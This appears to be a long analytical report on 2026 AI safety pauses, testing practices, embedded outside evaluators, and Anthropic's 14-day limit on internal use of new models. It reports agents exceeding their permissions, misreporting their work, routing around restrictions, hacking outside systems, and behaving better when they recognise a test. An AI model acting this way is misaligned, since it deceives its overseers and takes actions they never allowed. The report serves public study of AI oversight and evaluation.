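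Anthropic's claim that no incident caused the delay is plausible, but the summer's events probably influenced the decision. In August the company wrote that those events had made better cybersecurity even more urgent than it had believed. They could have led Anthropic to raise its standards without directly causing a delay three months later.

### The prospectus and the essay

Anthropic told investors about the delay a month before Amodei's essay, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. techtrenches.dev, a blog by a programmer who uses AI agents in his work, compares the two documents. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. The company listed this among the risks to its business, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce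 its revenue.

The two accounts agree on the basic facts, since six weeks is more than a month, but they differ in tone and in the reasons they give. In the essay, Amodei gave alignment as a second reason and presented the delay as proof of a higher standard. The difference in tone is not suspicious in itself, because a company writing to investors has to warn them about possible losses. The difference in reasons matters more. Preventing theft protects the public from criminals or hostile states that might misuse the model, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable asset from rivals. A delay for alignment has less of an immediate commercial benefit.

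The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had made the decision before it sold shares to the public on 19 November, so it cannot have invented the delay afterwards to improve its reputation. The company may still have chosen when to publicise the delay.

### Whether anyone can check

Techtrenches.dev objects that outsiders did not see the original November date or the schedule behind it, and will not see pretraining start. Anthropic also decides for itself when it has done enough. The site's view is still that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

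One reader raised a more specific doubt on LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss AI safety, after StanislavKrym (2026) posted the relevant passage there in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The reader asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be using the time and chips for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to keep racing, someone inside would expose it. A third thought the company would not throw away trust for such a small gain.

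These answers make an outright lie less likely, but they don't fully resolve the objection. An employee would have little to report if the schedule really had moved and the chips had gone to other profitable work. Legal liability would also do little in that case, since the statement about the delay could be true even if Anthropic lost very little progress. To know how much the delay slowed the company, an outsider would need the original schedule, the actual start date and a record of how the chips were used in between.

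Embedded evaluators could check all of this, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. METR had already been inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, including when Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors, but its November report was about how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

OpenAI's dates are hard to check too. The company announced its second restart three weeks late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual restraint is harder to sustain when a company's rival can see what it is doing only after a long delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not only case-by-case decisions.

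### What rivals did

Other developers kept releasing models during the summer pauses. Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, on 10 August, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). Epoch AI dates xAI's Grok 4.6 to 12 August, and Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash on 21 August. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, according to iClarified's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026).

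The two companies that had paused were also releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released Astra two days later. The programmer Willison noted on his blog that on launch day Astra scored five points below Fable 5.1 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Astra also scored below Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3. When Artificial Analysis revised its index a few days later, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place.

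Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, and the model took the lead on the revised Artificial Analysis index. Business Today reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially for a restricted group. The Chinese company Xiaomi also released open-weight models that month, after scaling up reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI was restricting (TechNode, *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning*, 2026).

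These releases show that a pause at one company did not lead the others to hold back finished models. They do not show that rivals sped up because OpenAI or Anthropic had paused, since the rivals must have started most of these models before the pauses. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), but he implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

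OpenAI and Anthropic were each dealing with incidents involving their own models, although Anthropic's summer halt resembles a response to OpenAI's. OpenAI influenced Anthropic mainly by disclosing what had happened, which led Anthropic to search its own records and find similar problems. It is a hopeful sign for openness about safety failures that the disclosure helped a direct competitor.

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Nolan suggests that the two companies were competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. If so, competition encouraged short pauses but discouraged long ones.

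### What a leading company can afford

OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to stop part of their training for a few weeks. Neither had to withdraw its main products, and both remained among the leading developers. Even leaving chips idle might cost less than one would expect. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train Astra. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 idle would cost about $100 million for two weeks or about $300 million for six. The larger figure is less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In practice, a company would use many of the chips for something else.

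The larger drawback of a pause is lost time. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial in such a close race. Scores on Epoch AI's index have recently risen about 1.6 points every six weeks, and only two points separated Astra from Fable 5.1 in mid-September. A pause that delayed the finished model by the full six weeks could therefore erase most of a lead that size.

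Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. According to techtrenches.dev, index funds had to buy the shares that day because the shares were joining a set of global indexes. The prospectus had already disclosed the delay, too.

Any loss of capability from the pauses will appear in later models. The large RL run that OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra, so the effect of the hold on capability could not be seen in the September release. Anthropic's delay will affect a model that the company has not begun to pretrain. If either decision gives rivals an advantage, that advantage is more likely to appear in 2027 than during the pauses.

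Neither company stopped completely for many months, which would have been a much harder test. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His argument applies to a long halt across the whole field. It does not justify a leading company refusing to take a few weeks to repair a known fault, since OpenAI and Anthropic both took that time in 2026 and remained among the leading developers.

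## Testing: from GPT-4o's short tests to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after fitting its safety tests in before a date that the company's leaders had already set. In September 2026 it called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in its tests. Both times OpenAI wrote the rules, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so comparing the two cases helps to explain when a test can stop a release.

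### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the safety framework it had adopted the previous December. The Washington Post reported that testers squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Employees had complained about the schedule and had been invited to a launch party before the tests began. One person familiar with the work said, "We basically failed at the process."

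OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An anonymous member of the testing team said a week had been long enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". He had seen the problem coming in April and agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team also spent weeks rehearsing and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

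The plan was a sensible precaution, but it meant that a bad result would have led OpenAI to launch a different version on the same date. The team also had to warn the internal group reviewing test results that it would have little time.

The one-week figure covers only part of the testing. In the *system card* for GPT-4o (a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found), OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside testers tried versions of the model from early March until late June, about six weeks after the launch on 13 May. OpenAI also held back some audio and video features while it did more safety work.

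Competition probably influenced the launch date. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to release GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after the launch. According to the same report, safety staff worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results, and an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. In the system card, published in August, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness as borderline "medium", a level its rules allowed it to release. Many employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the harm from hurrying seems to have been small, but OpenAI settled the question about persuasion only after releasing the model.

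### Less time and later reports in 2025

After GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would allow more time for testing, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it was allowing less. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had gone through six months of tests, while testers had only days for a new model, o3. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, a current tester says more powerful models call for more caution, not less.

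Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly by automating tests. Automation makes the comparison with GPT-4 less alarming. OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4 before ChatGPT set off the current race, so six months of testing was never normal for a company with close rivals.

Some developers were also slow to publish their test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card, a document much like a system card, about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model before launch and described the first release as experimental, although the public could already use it. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card six weeks later. A safety researcher at Anthropic, which competes with xAI, called the launch reckless.

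A company may test carefully and write up the results slowly, so a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor. But until the report is out, customers have to decide whether to use the model without knowing what the tests found, and outside researchers can't point out a missing test before the release. If a company can publish the report after launch without losing customers, it has little commercial reason to delay the launch until the report is ready.

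### What testers can't do in a few days

A model that does badly on a test may still be capable of the task. It may have refused a dangerous request, or failed because it had no practice. Testers can get around both problems by *fine-tuning* a copy, which means training it further on examples of the task. This takes special data, chips and often outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models to test for certain kinds of misuse. The Decoder points out, for example, that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o on one biological task but none for a newer model.

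Testers with a fixed deadline may also need to start on a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved partway through training. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test one version and release another. OpenAI maintained that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company wrote that outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. This largely addresses the concern about versions in o3's case, but not the concern about testing time.

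Rare faults are easy to miss in a small test. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in one task in 1,000. The chance that testers see this at least once in *n* tasks is

1 − 0.999^*n*

If a model exceeds its permissions in one task out of every 1,000 on average, a test of 300 tasks has a 26% chance of showing this at least once, and a test of 3,000 tasks has a 95% chance. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will exceed its permissions about 1,000 times a day. Computers can run 3,000 tasks quickly, but people still have to design realistic tasks and work out whether a strange result is a fault in the model or in the test.

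The most serious loss may be the time to fix the problems that tests find. If a round of tests takes one week and a repair takes two, a developer needs four weeks to test, repair and test again. If the tests find a problem with only one week left before the launch, the developer can release the model anyway, fall back on an older version or delay the launch. Managers who have already promised the date will find a delay the hardest to accept.

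### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. The model was supposed to handle longer tasks with less human help. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the release because the model had not met the company's standards in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

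The tests found two main problems. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking with the user, and it sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It was more deceptive than the previous model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe. OpenAI said Astra was not the model that had gained internet access on 20 September.

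Jain described a trade-off. OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, but such a model may also keep trying when it should stop and ask. For example, an agent that can't open a file could request permission or look for a way around the restriction. If training rewards only finished tasks, the model may learn to look for a way around. Customers want persistent agents, so competition for customers could encourage the behaviour that failed the test.

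OpenAI still had other recent models to sell when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the shelving, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. All three stayed in use. The company had also paused reinforcement learning for a second time, so it could not have used that method to correct GPT-6.1 Astra until October.

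On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Customers therefore got an improved Astra about two to seven weeks later than planned, depending on which October date OpenAI had in mind. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model scored 5.2% higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It also beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on that test, so the delay evidently did not stop OpenAI from competing.

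OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "critical" for cyberattacks and "high" for biology and chemistry. It was the first model the company had released to the public with a "high" rating for speeding up AI development. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. The ratings measure what the model can do and give little indication of whether it asks permission or reports its work honestly. A customer who wanted to know if OpenAI had corrected the faults in GPT-6.1 would need the results of the same tests on both models.

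The release came two days before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted the timing in more general terms. OpenAI could have chosen the date deliberately, but it also had an obvious reason to release a better and cheaper model as soon as it was ready.

### Why tests stopped one release and not the other

OpenAI had no alarming test results for GPT-4o before its launch, but critics say staff had too little time to look for problems. GPT-6.1 Astra did fail testing, and OpenAI shelved it as a result. The two cases therefore can't show that OpenAI would have released GPT-4o whatever the tests had found, or that it would now cancel any model that failed.

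Whether a developer has a commercial reason to hold a model back also depends on the kind of failure. An agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work is dangerous, and a bank or a hospital would hesitate to buy it. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, even though it wanted to release new models quickly. It has less commercial reason to hold back a model that serves its customers well but could also help a criminal attack somebody else. When OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, the company released the model with extra safeguards and gave only a small group access to its full abilities.

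OpenAI was also under much more scrutiny in 2026. Its models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Altman had publicly agreed in September that the industry should slow down. Another incident involving a newly released model would have been very embarrassing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that developers will show more restraint after a serious accident, and OpenAI's decision fits that prediction.

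OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite a close race. Six days earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had taken the lead on one widely used index, which gave OpenAI a reason to hurry. But OpenAI had a recent flagship on sale and expected to have another soon, so it could accept a delay of a few weeks. A company with one ageing model and little money would have found it harder to wait. How much a developer loses by acting on a bad test result seems to depend less on how close its rivals are than on what else it can sell in the meantime.

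### Outside tests in 2026

An outside evaluator can help only if it gets the right version of a model early enough and can publish what it finds. Timing has improved since GPT-4o. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, lists METR's evaluations with their dates. The GPT-4o evaluation is dated almost three months after the model's launch. The evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are dated the day of release, so METR must have begun work before the models were public.

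Other reviews still come after release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. It gave METR an unredacted version of its report, dated 11 February, on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the release. Such a review can expose a weak argument and improve the next report, but it comes too late to affect the initial decision to release the model.

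METR has also tried assessing companies on a regular schedule, separately from their releases. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies provided their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could read the models' raw *chains of thought*, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Each company then decided which parts of its private information METR could publish.

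This arrangement addresses a different complaint from the one about o3. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have too often tested only the final version of a model. A dangerous model may do harm inside the company long before its release, as happened with Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge by testing a model alone. Evaluators therefore need both early checkpoints, to catch problems during training, and the final version, to check what customers will get.

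Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show why it helps to have more than one tester. Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulated repeat of the July attack. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute's own simulations found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. The tests used different tasks, so both results may be correct, but someone who saw only OpenAI's would have thought Astra was the more restrained model.

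### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei promised that embedded evaluators would work at Anthropic continuously. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Altman promised outside evaluators the same "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to METR. Six people from METR received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a system with three levels. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see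 more and can publish without approval. Only METR has reached the highest level, which also gives it employee-like access.

OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for bad behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms.

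| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Agreed questions, models and periods | A few models, selected tests and records |
| Talking to staff | As with a colleague, apart from listed subjects | Only staff whom OpenAI has approved | Not mentioned in the published terms |
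| Limits on publication | No veto, but redactions in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information, and nothing on models used only in-house |

METR can see more at Anthropic than the assessors can at OpenAI, and Anthropic has less control over what METR publishes. Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

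Transluce writes that its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they have missed. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

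Apollo also can't easily publish what it learns from employees. It must establish the finding independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally, though it can report that OpenAI declined to do so. The ban on publishing Transluce's results for in-house models is more serious, because the models behind the worst incidents had not been released. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is above the company's managers, but the public and OpenAI's rivals will not see them.

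Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but says the programme does not meet Altman's promise. It may meet the weaker terms of the White House accord, which OpenAI cited in its announcement. Competition did spread the practice, as Amodei had hoped, since OpenAI made its promise in response to Anthropic's, but the version OpenAI put into effect was weaker than the one it promised. Companies can match a rival's announcement more easily than they can give outsiders free access to their offices.

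The evaluators also differ in how independent they are. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess, but the first embedded evaluator it named was the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Accenture could still do honest work, but it has more to lose from a damning report than METR does.

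Embedded evaluators also can't make up for a short test if the company releases the model before they finish. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it announced its four assessors and about two weeks before Transluce was due to start. The evaluators may influence later models through what they publish and what they tell the company, but OpenAI still decides whether to release them.

### Models that recognise a test

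More time and better access help only partly if a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Artificial tasks often contain clues, such as a made-up company or a password left in plain view. A model that has learned from many tests during training may recognise these clues and do what the scorer seems to want. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may act differently when they know they are being tested. Apollo and OpenAI also found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader wants over what the user asked for.

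Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 4% of real tasks, but recognises three-quarters of its tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see the fault in only 1% of tests. If they run four times as many, they will measure that 1% more precisely but still underestimate how often the fault occurs in real use.

A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions and misreported its work even though it may have suspected it was being tested, which makes OpenAI's decision to shelve it easier to defend. If a later model passes the same tests, it may have improved, or it may have become better at recognising them. The second explanation is more likely if the developer has trained the new model on tasks that resemble those tests.

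Evaluators have some ways to tell the difference. They can read the chain of thought for signs that the model suspects a test, although a model may not write down everything that influences it. They can compare checkpoints to see whether bad behaviour disappeared gradually or only in situations that look like tests. Records of the model's ordinary work for the company's staff may be the most useful comparison, because the model has less reason to think that work is being scored. Those records are private, so outsiders need access inside the company to use them.

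## Use inside the company: Anthropic's 14-day waiting period

Developers usually use a new model in their own research before any customer can use it, which helps them finish the next one sooner. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic set a small limit on this internal use. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

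### How a better model speeds up research

Suppose a developer needs six months to produce each generation of models, and each new model lets its researchers work 20% faster than the last. The next three generations then take 5, 4.2 and 3.5 months, so the developer finishes them in under 13 months, while a rival that doesn't use AI in its research needs 18. This lead grows with every generation, whereas a lead in sales can disappear when a competitor releases its next model. In practice, research often gets harder once the easy improvements are gone, which would narrow the gap.

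A developer also has a reason to use a model in-house before selling it. Once the model is on sale, rivals can use it in their own research.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of the business plan. Anthropic also listed the practice among the risks to investors. Its models now contribute to its research, so AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

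Its rivals want the same thing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic keeps an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extended the trend and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A few months of a company's ratings of itself are weak evidence for this forecast. The index also can't show how much faster the research goes, because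 giving AI a quarter of the work saves little time if that quarter wasn't causing the delays.

### What METR measured

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

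METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also weighing other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

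The 1.9 figure covers every cause of the faster pace, though news reports often shortened it to a claim that AI help had nearly doubled the pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of the causes. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025 than they do now. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. Staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone.

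The result depends a good deal on how METR analyses the scores. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure are that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated their ability, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other developers do.

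Much of the acceleration appears only in models that Anthropic has not released, three of which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Anthropic's estimate, published with Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's was higher because it included newer models.

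### Reasons to doubt the doubling

A change in training methods can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines four measures of progress since 2023 and finds strong evidence that progress sped up on three of them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seem to have driven the speed-up, since they improved two to three times as fast as other models.

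This could explain part of METR's result. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so METR's comparison period includes almost a year of slower progress before that. This lowers the old rate and makes the new one look faster by comparison. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, and that its index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR also gives reasons its estimate may be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

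Anthropic's staff gave far more dramatic estimates. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

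The arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *k* and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If half the work goes 12 times as fast, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85. Staff could therefore be right about how much faster AI makes the tasks they hand to it, while the company as a whole moves less than twice as fast. Researchers still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run.

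Counts of code have a similar weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR thinks later tools probably do speed programmers up, but it has had trouble measuring by how much. In a February update, METR (2026) said that more programmers were refusing to join the experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too small. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record their time on each task.

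METR (2026) applied the same caution to Anthropic when it reviewed the company's February risk report in May. It found that the report gave inadequate support for its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey from which readers could learn little about the overall risk.

METR's later finding is harder to dismiss because it rests on more than surveys and surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evidence supports an acceleration due partly to AI, but it doesn't establish that the pace has doubled.

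### What the rule covers

Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment. It begins when training ends and applies to each model that, in Amodei's words, "advances the frontier of capabilities". During the 14 days, Anthropic may use the model for safety and alignment tests once it considers internal use safe, according to Revistaeyn.com's *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA*. The company plans to publish updates as it adjusts the period.

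Anthropic decides which models qualify. "The frontier" could mean the best model in the industry or the best that Anthropic has made. Revistaeyn.com uses the second meaning, which covers more models. Under the first, Anthropic could start using a new model internally without waiting whenever a rival had a better one. A developer could also avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, none of which seemed large enough to count.

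A checkpoint from the last week of training may be almost as capable as the finished model, so a strict rule would also have to cover checkpoints. Otherwise, a developer could use one for research before the 14 days begin.

The purpose of the work is the hardest thing to judge. AI companies have long used models to filter training data and make chips calculate more efficiently. Amodei calls such uses mundane and places them at the opposite end of a spectrum from models that build their successors alone. But cleaner data and faster chips also make the next model better. An engineer might use the new model to repair software that runs both safety tests and training, and Anthropic would have to decide whether that repair was safety work. Lorica thinks METR's findings make it more urgent to settle what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

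An outside evaluator could check much of this from records inside the company, using training logs to see when a run ended and access logs to see which teams used the model afterwards. To test the exemption, the evaluator could read a random sample of sessions that staff labelled as safety work. If 2% of those sessions were really capability research, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. METR has enough access at Anthropic to attempt this check, but rivals would have to trust METR's report of the result.

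The rule should slow Anthropic only slightly, because its researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they could do in just under 12 days what takes two weeks with the old one, so Anthropic loses a little over two days. The rule was also introduced too late to apply to the models behind METR's estimate, which had all finished training by October.

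The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, separately from the delay to its next pretraining run. The deployment delay may matter more than the 14-day rule because it can hold back uses that the rule allows.

### Two weeks alone, two or three months together

| | Anthropic's rule | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must wait? | Anthropic | Every frontier developer |
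| How long? | 14 days, which Anthropic may change | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
| Which models? | Those that advance the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities |
| What is allowed meanwhile? | Safety and alignment tests | Narrow exceptions for safety work |
| Who could extend it? | Anthropic | A qualified agency, by a substantial amount |

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is four to six times as long as Anthropic's own. Some of the difference may be sensible caution, since a short wait lets a company test a new rule with less disruption. But Amodei presumably proposed 60 to 90 days because he thinks people need about that long to study a powerful model, and he has not offered to wait that long alone. The gap therefore roughly indicates how much safety Anthropic thinks it has to give up unless its rivals wait too.

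A 90-day wait would allow much better checks than the 14-day one. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 77 days, which would fit within the longer wait. In two weeks, evaluators can run prepared tests and look for obvious faults, but they have little time to investigate a strange result or wait for a fix. Anthropic can use the model once the 14 days are over, whether or not outside evaluators have finished.

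A 60-day wait is also longer than the seven weeks a model typically spends at the top of Epoch AI's index. If only one company waited that long, a rival could take the lead before the company's best model had done any capability research. The company could still use its previous model for that research, so the wait would set it back by less than 60 days, but executives may pay more attention to the length of the wait than to the smaller setback.

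### Why competition presses so hard here

Customers can try a released model, reporters can compare it with others and researchers can read its system card. A model used only by its developer gets none of this scrutiny. No customer is waiting for a safety report on it, and the developer benefits from using it right away. Competition for customers may lead a company to fix an unreliable product, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it gives the company much less reason to test an in-house model that its staff find useful.

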